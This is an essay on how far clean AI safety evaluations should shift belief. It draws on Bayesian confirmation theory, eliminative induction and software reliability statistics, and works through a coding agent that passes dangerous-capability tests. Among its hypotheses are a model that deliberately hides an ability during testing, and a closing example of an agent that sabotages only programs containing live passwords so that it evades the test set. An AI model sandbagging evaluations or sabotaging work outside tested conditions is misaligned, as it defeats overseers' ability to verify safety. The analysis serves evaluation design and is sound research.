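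People can often eliminate a rival without exact probabilities. Hawthorne's example is continental drift. The coasts of Africa and South America match in shape, geology and related species. Nobody could say exactly how probable these matches are if the continents have always been where they are now, but experts can agree that they are far more probable if the continents were once joined. Even so, geologists largely dismissed the evidence until the 1960s. They knew of no mechanism that could push a continent through the ocean floor, so their prior probability for drift was low enough to offset an extreme likelihood ratio.

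### One test and four hypotheses

Suppose the coding agent has passed a test for a dangerous ability, and a reviewer complains that the testers made little effort to elicit it. The pass has three stated explanations. The model may be safe because it lacks the ability, it may have the ability but the weak elicitation missed it, or it may have deliberately hidden it. The catch-all is that the model is dangerous and passed for some reason nobody has stated.

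The testers run a second test with much better elicitation, and the model passes again. The probabilities below are invented, and $u$ is the unknown probability of a pass under the catch-all hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Probability of a pass | Odds relative to "safe", before | Odds relative to "safe", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.95 | | |
| Ability missed by weak elicitation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
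| Ability deliberately hidden | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Catch-all | 0.05 | $u$ | 0.10 | 0 to 0.11 |
| **Odds against "safe"** | | | **1.00** | **0.35 to 0.45** |

The credence in "safe" rises from 0.5 to between 0.69 (if $u$ is 1) and 0.74 (if $u$ is 0). Nearly all of the gain comes from the weak-elicitation rival, whose credence falls from 0.30 to less than 0.05. The pass hardly changes the odds between "hidden" and "safe". The credence in hidden ability also rises, from 0.15 to about 0.20, because part of the credence lost by the weak-elicitation rival shifts to it.

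A team that kept a list of defeaters would reach much the same conclusion, crossing off weak elicitation and leaving hidden ability open. The Bayesian version adds an estimate of how much hidden ability matters. Here, hidden ability accounts for well over half of the remaining odds against safety.

Astronomers faced a similar situation after Galileo observed the phases of Venus. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, points out that the full set of phases had a probability of 1 on the Copernican theory and 0 on the Ptolemaic one, seemingly eliminating the latter. But the phases were predicted equally well by Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Tycho's system also predicted no annual shift in the stars' positions, and nobody at the time could detect one. To explain this, Copernicans had to add that the stars were enormously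 far away.

Salmon allows such rescues, but they lower the theory's prior probability. An extra assumption can make the evidence certain on a theory, but the theory's prior must then be multiplied by the assumption's. In the example, a critic could rescue the weak-elicitation hypothesis by adding that the new elicitation was too weak as well. That combined hypothesis makes a pass certain, but if better elicitation works nine times out of ten, its prior is only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The original hypothesis already contributes 0.03 to the probability of a pass, so the critic gains nothing by rewording it.

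### Whether a rival has to have a name

The philosopher Philip Kitcher rejected the Bayesian account of confirmation and held that confirming a hypothesis means eliminating its alternatives. Vineberg (1996), in *Eliminative Induction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, finds his version of eliminativism unsatisfactory and thinks his objections work only against an overly restrictive form of Bayesianism. She agrees with John Earman, who had studied how physicists narrowed down theories of gravity, that Bayesians must incorporate parts of the eliminative approach. An obvious candidate is listing the hypotheses to be tested, since Bayes' theorem can redistribute credence among hypotheses but doesn't generate new ones.

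Vineberg accepts that whenever the probability of H goes up, the probability of some alternative goes down. But the alternative may simply be "not H". She holds that evidence can confirm a theory without eliminating any explicit, non-trivial rival, or even making one less probable.

This limits Hawthorne's thesis more than it may seem to. In the example, the probability of a pass, averaged over the three ways of being unsafe, is between 0.33 and 0.43, depending on $u$. Someone who knew that figure could calculate the new credence in "safe" without listing the ways of being unsafe. Clinics can often do this from their records. Evaluators of AI models have no such records, so they have to build the average from separate judgements about particular ways a test could miss a problem. For them, elimination is the practical way to estimate the likelihood ratio, though the theory of confirmation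 doesn't require it.

### The catch-all problem

The table leaves $u$ blank because nobody can say how probable a pass is on hypotheses that nobody has stated. Salmon, who takes the name "catchall" from Abner Shimony, calls the question "utterly intractable" because answering it would require predicting the future course of science. A stated hypothesis such as "the testers' prompts were too weak" allows at least a rough estimate because it describes a mechanism, which the catch-all does not.

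The simplest response is to reserve a small credence for the catch-all, as the example does, and accept the resulting uncertainty, which depends on the size of the reserve. If the reserve were 0.20 instead of 0.05, with the other priors scaled down to match, the posterior for "safe" would be between 0.54 and 0.74. Changing this largely arbitrary number leaves the top of the range where it was but lowers the bottom by about 15 percentage points.

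Hawthorne expects the reserve to shrink as research goes on, because the prior for each new hypothesis comes out of the catch-all's. For example, a reviewer might suggest that the test software blocked a tool the model needed. If this hypothesis gets 0.02 of the catch-all's 0.05, and the probability of a pass under it is 0.95, the range for "safe" narrows from 0.69–0.74 to 0.69–0.72, which lowers the developer's best case.

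This is reasonable, but it assumes that the original reserve was large enough. If a reviewer finds a serious new possibility in an afternoon, that is a reason to think there are more. A team might sensibly respond by increasing the catch-all's share, but that means revising the priors, and Bayes' theorem provides no rule for doing so.

Salmon's own solution is to compare only the stated theories. The catch-all then cancels out, because it appears only in the overall probability of the evidence, which is the same for every theory. In the example, "safe" ends up about 16 times as probable as "missed by weak elicitation" and 3.5 times as probable as "hidden", whatever $u$ is.

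A ranking may be enough for a scientist choosing which theory to work on, but the top-ranked theory can still be wrong. Salmon describes how, in the 1830s, the physicist David Brewster still preferred the theory that light consists of particles to the theory that it consists of waves in an aether. Each side could point to phenomena that the other struggled to explain. Salmon observes that both theories, in their nineteenth-century forms, faced insuperable difficulties, so whichever ranked higher would still have been wrong. A developer can also choose not to release the model, an option that isn't part of the ranking. To choose between releasing and waiting, it needs to know how probable it is that the model is safe, and it can't get that probability just from ranking "safe" above two named rivals.

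Even without the missing information, we can bound a hypothesis's probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic, the probability calculated against the stated rivals alone is an upper bound on the actual probability. In the example that bound is 0.74, so a developer who needs 0.9 falls short even if the list of rivals is complete. This helps a regulator who wants to refuse a release. The developer needs a lower bound, which requires someone to limit the catch-all's prior and then assume the worst-case value of $u$.

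Assuming the worst case for $u$ has odd effects over many tests. Suppose the testers repeat the better-elicited test, with independent results and a catch-all hypothesis under which every pass is certain. The credence in "safe" climbs to about 0.75 after 11 passes, then falls to about 0.06 after 100. It falls because a safe model was expected to fail about one test in twenty, through some fault in the testing, and those failures never came. After 100 passes, almost anyone would conclude that the test was more reliable than they had thought, not that the model was dangerous. Assuming the worst case for $u$ is reasonable for a single test, but over a long series the testers would also have to reconsider the other numbers.

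Eliminative induction has the same gap at an earlier step. McCoy (2021) divides the method into two steps, listing the possibilities and then using evidence to eliminate them, in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*. He thinks philosophers have defended the second step well but nobody has given a compelling justification for the first. One of his cases is Einstein's search for the equations of general relativity. On John Norton's reconstruction, Einstein started from a class of possible equations relating gravity to energy and momentum, then eliminated all but one using a few requirements, such as agreement with Newton's theory where that theory works. The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion is only as secure as the assumption that the true equation was in the starting class.

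In a safety case, that assumption is the claim that the list of doubts is complete. A Bayesian who reserves 0.05 for the catch-all has the same doubt as an engineer who is 95% confident in the completeness claim. Under Assurance 2.0, the engineer can accept this doubt as tolerable without putting a number on it, but the Bayesian must include the 0.05 in the calculation. That makes a target like 99.9%, which some safety cases would need, very hard to reach. Even if the tests had completely ruled out both stated rivals, a single pass would raise the probability of "safe" to 99.9% only if $u$ were below 0.01.

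McCoy's remedy is to count a broader kind of evidence, which the philosopher Richard Dawid calls meta-empirical. This is evidence about the state of the inquiry rather than its subject, such as a long search that found no further alternatives. Bayesians can use it too. Suppose a team of outside reviewers would have a 50% chance of finding a new way for the model to be dangerous if there were one. If they look and find nothing, a catch-all credence of 0.05 falls to about 0.026. Here elimination and Bayesian updating lead to the same practical advice, which is to search for new dangers as well as run more tests. The 50% is still a judgement about things nobody has thought of, but it concerns the reviewers, and people can check their record by planting flaws for them to find.

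### Norton's dissent

Even if Bayesian reasoning is elimination by degrees, elimination needs more than the probability calculus. Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls absorbing other forms of inference into Bayesianism "annexation" and doubts that it achieves much. Bayesians can reproduce most principles of good inference, but often by assuming them in probabilistic language. In the worked example, the pass hardly counts against "hidden" because of the 0.9 in the table. That number came from a view about how a model that was hiding something would behave, and anyone with that view could have seen the problem without Bayes' theorem.

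Norton holds that no single logic of induction applies everywhere, and that the facts of each domain determine which inferences are justified there. The laws of quantum mechanics give the chance that an atom will decay within an hour, so they justify using probabilities in that case. He also describes physical systems whose laws allow several futures but give no probabilities for any of them. In those systems, calling one future twice as probable as another claims more knowledge than the laws provide.

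The catch-all's $u$ looks like a case of this kind. Also, credences in a claim and its denial have to add up to 1, so a low credence in one means a high credence in the other. A reviewer who has no idea whether the list is complete can't express that by giving both answers a low credence.

In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton criticizes the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's argument about why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen reasoned that only one possible world has nothing in it, while infinitely many have something, so if credence is spread roughly evenly over the worlds, the probability that there would be nothing is 0. Norton considers this a fallacy because it draws a very strong conclusion from almost no information. A safety reviewer could make the same mistake by spreading credence evenly over every conceivable way for a model to be dangerous. There are endlessly many such ways, so the hypothesis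 that the model is safe would have almost no credence before the first test.

Letting $u$ range from 0 to 1 is a common way to avoid inventing a number. Norton thinks that such "imprecise" probabilities hide the theory's limits instead of extending them. That seems too harsh here, because the resulting range is narrow enough to be informative and shows what is unknown. His criticism would be nearly right if the catch-all prior were 0.5.

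Norton calls Bayesian methods "a wonderful instrument" where the facts supply the probabilities, and he does not want to abolish them. They are especially useful for combining evidence that points in different directions. Fossils once suggested that the Earth was old, while its cool temperature suggested that it was young, and a rule such as "infer the best explanation" is little help with that conflict. Norton also says that rules for turning beliefs into actions make most sense at a racetrack or in an engineering project, where people have to act on what they believe. A release decision is an engineering decision, so his objection applies less strongly to a developer who uses rough credences to decide what to do than to the idea that evaluation results have an exact evidential worth that everyone ought to recognise.

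The dissent does not support using a bare list of defeaters either. To cross off "weak elicitation", a team has to judge that the model would probably have failed the new test if the doubt had been well founded, which is a judgement about likelihood even if the team puts no number on it.

### Confirmation measures in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two approaches in their framework for safety cases. They require the steps from lower claims to higher ones to be deductive and every doubt to be dealt with. The step from evidence to the lowest claims can't be deductive, so they judge the evidence with measures from Bayesian confirmation theory. When a piece of evidence has enough weight, the claim it supports can serve as a premise in the argument.

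They begin with the obvious proposal, which is to accept a claim C when $P(C \mid E)$ is above some threshold. But the evidence may be just as probable on the claim's negation, which they call the counterclaim, so they turn to measures that compare the two likelihoods. I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on breaking codes in the Second World War, used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Another popular measure, due to John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, depends only on the likelihood ratio, $L$:

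$$\frac{L - 1}{L + 1}$$

The confirmation measure runs from −1 to 1. It is near 0 when the evidence does little to distinguish the claim from the counterclaim, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether each test result is correct. The evidence for the oracle's soundness is that it performed well on the previous version of the system. In their example, the requirements have changed a little since then, which undermines evidence that otherwise seems strong. The old results don't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements, so without further information the measure is 0 and the evidence is worthless. An AI developer who validated a scoring script on last year's tasks should likewise ask whether the requirements have changed.

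Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that engineers usually use rough grades such as low, medium and high instead of calculating the measure. They value the exercise mainly because it makes people consider the counterclaim. Doing so can expose a gap between the evidence and the claim, and can prompt a search for evidence that the claim is false. Both are ways of finding defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby also see the measures as helping to counter confirmation bias.

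For the second test of the coding agent, the measure for "safe" is between 0.38 and 0.48, depending on $u$. Calculating it against one rival at a time is more informative. The pass scores 0.81 against weak elicitation and 0.03 against hidden ability. These two figures measure how far the test eliminated each doubt, which neither a count of removed defeaters nor the single overall score does.

The overall score also depends on how credence is divided among the rivals, although the formula appears to contain no priors. Swapping the priors of the two stated rivals, so that hidden ability has 0.30 and weak elicitation 0.15, lowers the upper figure from 0.48 to 0.25 with everything else unchanged. A high score also doesn't make the claim probable. The abnormal mammograms discussed earlier score about 0.78, though few of those patients had cancer. A team that accepts claims as premises because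 the evidence scores well therefore needs to check separately that the claims were plausible to begin with.

### Whether confirmation has a use

Brössel and Huber (2014), in *Bayesian Confirmation*, argue that none of these measures can serve the purpose for which philosophers wanted confirmation. Carl Hempel hoped that a theory of confirmation would provide standards of rational belief, so that people could find out that the evidence confirms a hypothesis and therefore believe it more strongly. But Bayesians define confirmation in terms of credences. To establish that a pass confirms "safe", a developer must already have settled how probable a pass is on each hypothesis and how probable each hypothesis is. It can work out its new credence from those probabilities alone, so finding that the pass confirms "safe" adds nothing.

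One way to avoid this problem is to define confirmation with probabilities that are not anyone's credences, as Hawthorne does. On his view, degrees of confirmation should influence belief but do not measure it. Brössel and Huber reply that nobody has shown that such probabilities exist or how to determine them, and compare the proposal to a deus ex machina.

Bradley (2018), in *What Is Bayesian Confirmation for?*, defends the escape by appealing to physical chances. If a machine tosses a coin with a bias towards heads, the fact that this machine is tossing the coin confirms "heads", whatever anyone believes, and people who know the chances should adjust their credences to match. Evaluations could come close to this where testers have measured how often a test catches models that they deliberately made dangerous. Testers can then base their credence on the measured rate, but they have nothing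 to measure for the catch-all hypothesis.

Bradley's other replies work even if credences are all there is. People often know that evidence confirms a hypothesis without knowing the exact credences. If someone gave Einstein's theory a credence of 0.5 in 1918, and we learn only that Eddington's 1919 eclipse photographs confirmed it for them, we can conclude that their credence should have risen. Coarse concepts can also give better explanations. A square peg fails to fit a round hole because it is square, and a description of every molecule in it would explain this less well.

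These replies show that "confirms" is useful shorthand, but they don't restore what Hempel hoped for. The shorthand leaves out how much the credence should rise, which a release decision depends on.

Confirmation may be more useful for choosing the next test. Brössel and Huber consider weighting the Kemeny–Oppenheim score of each possible result by the probability of that result, then adding these up. In their formula, positive and negative scores cancel out, so with a prior of 0.5, even a perfect test would score 0. Using the absolute values of the scores fixes this. With $u$ set at 0.5, the better-elicited test in the example then scores 0.57, while a test with the old, weak elicitation, which a model with a missed ability would pass 90% of the time, scores 0.09. A developer with the budget for one more test could use that comparison to choose between them.

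Brössel and Huber nevertheless conclude that Bayesians can't use confirmation in this way. Most Bayesians want evidence that everyone already knows to count as confirming, but such evidence adds no further support. Bradley answers that a theory of confirmation can cover both known evidence and evidence not yet known. Before a fair die lands, "the number will be even" confirms "it will be a six" because it would raise the probability from 1/6 to 1/3. A Bayesian can say this while still looking for an account of how known evidence confirms. Even if no such account succeeds, the Bayesian concept would still measure how much support a future test could provide.

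## How much a clean evaluation can shift belief

The likelihood ratio of a pass depends on how often an unsafe model would pass, and for the coding agent that figure was a guess. It can be calculated in one common kind of evaluation, where testers run many similar trials and "unsafe" means failing at some stated rate. The chance that an unsafe model gets through every trial without a failure is small when the harm is common, but becomes close to certain as the harm gets rarer.

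### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a fraction $p$ of prompts, and each response is independent of the others. The probability of $n$ harmless responses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Comparing an unsafe rate with a safe one gives

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-p_{\text{safe}}}\right)^n$$

This is the likelihood ratio in favour of the *unsafe* hypothesis, the inverse of the form used in earlier sections, so a lower value is stronger evidence of safety.

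Kaur applies the formula to AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and a safe model to half as many, the reduction safety reports most often claim, then a clean run is 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the safe one. Someone who thought the model 10% likely to be unsafe should now think it 7.9% likely. The evidence is weak because even the unsafe model would average only about half a harmful response per run. If the unsafe rate were one in 100 and the safe rate still half that, the unsafe model would average about five and would rarely produce a clean run. The ratio would then be 0.07, and the same person's estimate should fall from 10% to 0.8%.

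The number of clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift is roughly 2.3 divided by the difference between the two rates. The table gives exact figures for the safe rate Kaur chose and for a safe rate of zero.

| Unsafe rate | Ratio after 520 clean prompts, safe rate half the unsafe rate | Ratio after 520 clean prompts, safe rate zero | Clean prompts for a tenfold shift, safe rate half | Clean prompts for a tenfold shift, safe rate zero |
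|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 458 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 4,602 | 2,302 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 46,049 | 23,025 |

Setting the safe rate to zero halves the number of prompts needed, while setting it to 90% of the unsafe rate raises the first row's figure from 458 to about 2,300. The strength of a clean result therefore depends on which two hypotheses are compared. Kaur's choice suits a developer who claims that a new model is twice as safe as the last one. It suits a deployment claim about catastrophe less well, because a model that causes a catastrophe once in 2,000 prompts would hardly count as safe. Whichever safe rate one picks, each tenfold drop in the unsafe rate requires ten times as many prompts.

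"Unsafe" also covers many failure rates, and clean trials make the high ones improbable first. Suppose that a safe model never fails and that an unsafe model's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.52 after 520 clean prompts and 0.20 after 5,000. At 5,000, nearly 99% of the remaining credence in "unsafe" belongs to the rate of one in 10,000. Another 5,000 clean prompts would lower the odds of that rate, relative to "safe", by only about 40%.

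### The rule of three

A clean run always gives an upper bound on the harm rate. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts would be $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Testers who see no failures can therefore report with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" The exact bound is 0.57%, or one in 174, for 520 clean prompts, and one in 701 for 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight suites Kaur audited.

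The 95% describes the testing procedure and is not a credence about this model. Testers who always calculate their bound this way will get one above the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate is. The probability that this particular model's rate is below the bound depends on the prior. For example, if a reviewer knows that 95% of comparable models have a harm rate of one in 100 and the other 5% have a rate of one in 1,000, then after 520 clean prompts, her credence that this model's rate is below 0.57% should be about 85%. If she had started by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally credible, her credence would have been almost exactly 95%, which is probably why people so often treat confidence levels as credences.

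Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, preferred credences to confidence bounds because someone deciding whether to use a system wants the probability that it will fail. A confidence bound instead concerns an unknown failure rate and relies on hypothetical experiments.

### A clean run against a single failure

In the coding-agent example, a failure moved the credence much further than a pass. Kaur shows that a pass can move it further if the harm is common enough. With 520 prompts and a safe rate half the unsafe one, a clean run and a run with exactly one failure shift the odds equally, in opposite directions, at an unsafe rate of about one in 750. If the harm is rarer than that, the failure shifts them more. At one in 1,000, a single failure multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 1.54, while a clean run divides them by 1.30. For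 very rare harms, a clean run barely changes the odds, while a single failure still doubles them.

A clean run is stronger evidence of safety when the harm is more common, but this is limited reassurance because even a single failure can then favor the safer hypothesis. A single failure is no evidence either way when the unsafe rate is one in 375, and it favors the safer hypothesis when the rate is higher. At an unsafe rate of one in 100, one failure in 520 divides the odds of "unsafe" by about 7, because an unsafe model would fail about five times on average and the safer one two or three times. A clean run divides the odds by 14. Kaur is right that the clean run is the stronger evidence here, but both results favor the safer hypothesis. A clean run outweighs a failure that favors the unsafe hypothesis only when the unsafe rate is between one in 750 and one in 375.

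This also depends on assuming that a safe model can sometimes fail. If the safe hypothesis is that the model never produces the harm, a single genuine failure refutes it, and no clean run can shift belief as much.

### How much evidence is enough

Whether a tenfold shift is sufficient depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Releasing has the lower expected cost when the odds after testing are at most $1/L$. The clean run must therefore bring the likelihood ratio down to

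$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

Kaur's example is a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. The ratio must fall to 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts at an unsafe rate of one in 100 and 92,097 at one in 10,000. With the coding agent's prior of 0.9 for safety, 478 clean prompts are enough at the one-in-100 rate.

If the developer starts out 99.5% sure that the model is safe, $\tau$ is about 2, and the rule permits release without any test. That is correct if the 99.5% is well founded, so a regulator should ask for the developer's prior and the grounds for it as well as the scores.

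### What counts as a trial

All of this assumes independent trials, and benchmark prompts seldom are. Authors often write them from a small number of templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts per template and $\rho$ the correlation between responses to the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153. At an unsafe rate of one in 100, the clean run then divides the odds of "unsafe" by about 2 instead of 14. (Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only an approximation.)

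Developers don't always publish enough data to make the correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. A claim about deployment should use the rate per response, since users receive responses, and readers can't calculate that rate from the card.

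Repeating the same task is still worthwhile, because a model may do damage on some runs and not on others. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of irreversible damage by AI agents across 20 tasks, found that the smallest model caused damage on seven tasks and the most capable one, Claude Opus 4.6, on only one. On that one task, however, a single audit run missed the damage 84% of the time. If runs are independent, testers would need 18 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Running each task 18 times would be a good test of those 20 tasks but would reveal very little about any others.

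The same problem is worse with human red-teamers, who adapt as they attack a model. An expert who tries 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur thinks developers are most likely to misuse the arithmetic in their own favour by miscounting these trials.

### Why elicitation needs a positive control

A skilled attack that fails can still provide as much evidence as thousands of clean benchmark prompts. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the probabilities that the attack draws out the harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. These replace the two harm rates in the formula. If $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a single failed attack has a ratio of $0.1/0.9$, which divides the odds of "unsafe" by 9. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much at a harm rate of one in 1,000.

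For a failed attack to be evidence that a model is acceptable, the procedure must succeed less often against acceptable models than against unsafe ones, however high its success rate against unsafe models. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, its failure is no evidence either way. If its success rate against acceptable models is 85% instead, five complete attacks that all fail are still weaker evidence than one failed attack by the procedure in the previous paragraph.

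To measure $q_1$, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures detect the ability. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a model passed because it lacks the ability or because the attack was too weak to reveal it.

The estimate of $q_1$ is also uncertain because it comes from a limited number of control models. Suppose testers build ten control models and catch nine. This gives an estimate of 0.9 for $q_1$, but a 95% lower bound is only about 0.61. Using that bound, with $q_0$ still 0.1, one failed attack divides the odds by 2.3 instead of 9. If the real model recognises tests in a way that the control models do not, even the lower bound is too high.

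### Concluding that an ability is absent

Evaluators can also use a hypothesis test. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set a threshold $p_0$ and ask when $k$ successes in $n$ trials justify concluding that the model's true success rate is below it. The test assumes that the rate is at or above the threshold and rejects this assumption only if $k$ or fewer successes would then be improbable. At a threshold of 1% and an error rate of 5%, rejecting it requires 299 trials with no successes, or 473 with one.

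A reanalysis of published data found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that an ability was absent were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The power of a test is its chance of reaching a conclusion when the conclusion is true. In an extreme case, 520 trials are used to show that a rate is below one in 1,000. A model exactly at that threshold would have a 59% chance of a clean run, so no result could justify the conclusion. Even a test of adequate size can have low power. With a threshold of 1%, a model whose true rate is 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success, so a test that allows no successes would usually fail a model at half the threshold.

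Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's remedy is a sequential test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. *agent-risk* (2026), which concerns changes to AI agents, uses a test of the same family. Testers keep a running total that starts at zero, adding a little for each harmless result and subtracting a lot for each harmful one. The total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of safety. They certify the agent if the total reaches an upper limit, and stop without certifying if it falls to a lower limit or they run out of cases. With a safe rate of 0.5%, an unsafe rate of 1% and a 5% chance of wrongly certifying, each harmful result cancels 138 harmless ones, and an agent with no harmful results is certified after 595 trials. That is more than the 299 needed when a single failure ends the test, but this test can continue after an occasional failure. The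 5% limit holds even though the testers look at the total after every trial, which would invalidate an ordinary test.

Testing for many abilities at once creates more chances for error. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of abilities. With ten abilities, the 299 clean trials needed rise to 528 for each. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) appears to give the opposite advice, recommending lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks.

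Both can be right because they start from opposite assumptions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* deals with experiments on whether AI helps people do harm. These usually start by assuming no effect, so a strict correction makes it harder to detect danger. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming that the ability is present, so a strict correction makes it harder to declare the model safe. For the same reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* says researchers should show that any effect lies within limits they set in advance, rather than only fail to find a significant effect.

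### Ultra-low failure rates in older software

Engineers of safety-critical software encountered these limits decades ago. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this requirement is not absurd, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure.

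They ask what an observer should conclude from $t_0$ hours of testing without a failure. If every failure rate is equally credible beforehand, the probability of surviving a further $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Similarly, under the rule of succession, 100 safe results gave about even odds that the next 100 would also be safe. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, a system would first have to run without failing for a billion hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years.

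Even with a better prior, a clean test may add little confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to be 50% confident, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system will last another million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must start out 46% confident, so the test adds only four percentage points.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They assumed that developers could rarely afford more than ten copies. AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so this part of the argument is now somewhat weaker. But Butler and Finelli also noted that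 testers have to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This problem remains when testers check an agent's code for a fault that may be a well-hidden backdoor.

Fixing the faults that testing uncovers does not solve the problem. The most serious faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them brings less improvement. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure. The same presumably applies to a developer that retrains its model after a failed evaluation, since the earlier clean results came from a different model.

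They advised designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, engineers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. The rest of the protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

### Worst-case priors

Since so much depends on the prior, some engineers state only the part of it that they can defend. An assessor might justify 90% confidence that a failure rate is at most one in 10,000, but have no idea how to distribute that 90% within the range or the other 10% above it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from a simple expert claim about the probability of failure. Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew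 out of such work, considers every prior that fits the assessor's statement, updates each by Bayes' theorem, and reports the worst result.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the probability that the next $m$ uses will be free of failures. For the assessor above, with $m = 1{,}000$, the worst-case probability is 0.81 before any tests, 0.88 after 1,000 clean trials, and 0.90 after 10,000. It can never exceed about 0.905, the chance of 1,000 failure-free uses if the failure rate is exactly one in 10,000, because the assessor never claimed that the rate was lower.

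The prior behind the 0.88 assigns 90% credence to a failure rate of one in 10,000 and 10% to a rate of about one in 1,200. A rate much higher than one in 1,200 would probably have caused a failure in the first 1,000 trials, and a much lower one would probably cause none in the next 1,000. The most worrying hypothesis after a clean evaluation is therefore that the harm is just rare enough for the evaluation to have missed it. Salako and Muhammad stress that nobody has to believe such a prior, and that the worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed.

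The method is conservative about the prior but assumes independent trials. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant impact. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors do not need this assumption. Dropping it would suit benchmarks built from templates.

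### When good news lowers confidence

As an earlier example showed, a pass can lower confidence in safety if capable, harmful models pass more often than incapable ones. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found another way for good results to lower confidence. They modelled a safety argument with two "legs". One is testing, with an oracle to judge the results, and the other is a formal check of the program against its specification. Either the oracle or the specification may be wrong, and if one is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too.

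In one example, an expert starts out 99.6% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the expert's confidence drops to 66.8%. The expert thinks an acceptable system would typically fail about once in 2,500 demands, and so expects about seven failures. Finding none suggests that the test oracle is broken. The expert's credence that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%, which also makes the expert more suspicious that the specification, and so the system, is bad. An AI developer could be in the same position if a scoring script marked thousands of outputs as harmless without a single false alarm.

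Adding a second line of favourable evidence can also lower confidence in a claim. In another example, clean testing alone raises confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a formal check alone raises it to 96.6%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. The claim is then about 90 times as likely to be false as it was after the tests alone.

Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search and say that some of the numbers look unrealistic. They take no position on whether real experts ever hold such beliefs. They also give a more ordinary example, in which each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12% and the two together leave 4.5%. The effect of testing cannot occur if the claim is that the system *never* fails, because a perfect system is certain to pass. It can occur if the claim tolerates a low rate of harm, as most deployment claims do.

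### From the test to deployment

Even a million clean trials bound the harm rate only for the kind of task tested. Kaur gives a simple proof using a model that does harm only on a certain set of tasks. If that set is arbitrarily rare in the test but makes up nearly all of deployment, the model will pass the test and do harm almost every time someone uses it. A coding agent that sabotages only programs containing live passwords would be such a model if the testers had removed all passwords from their examples.

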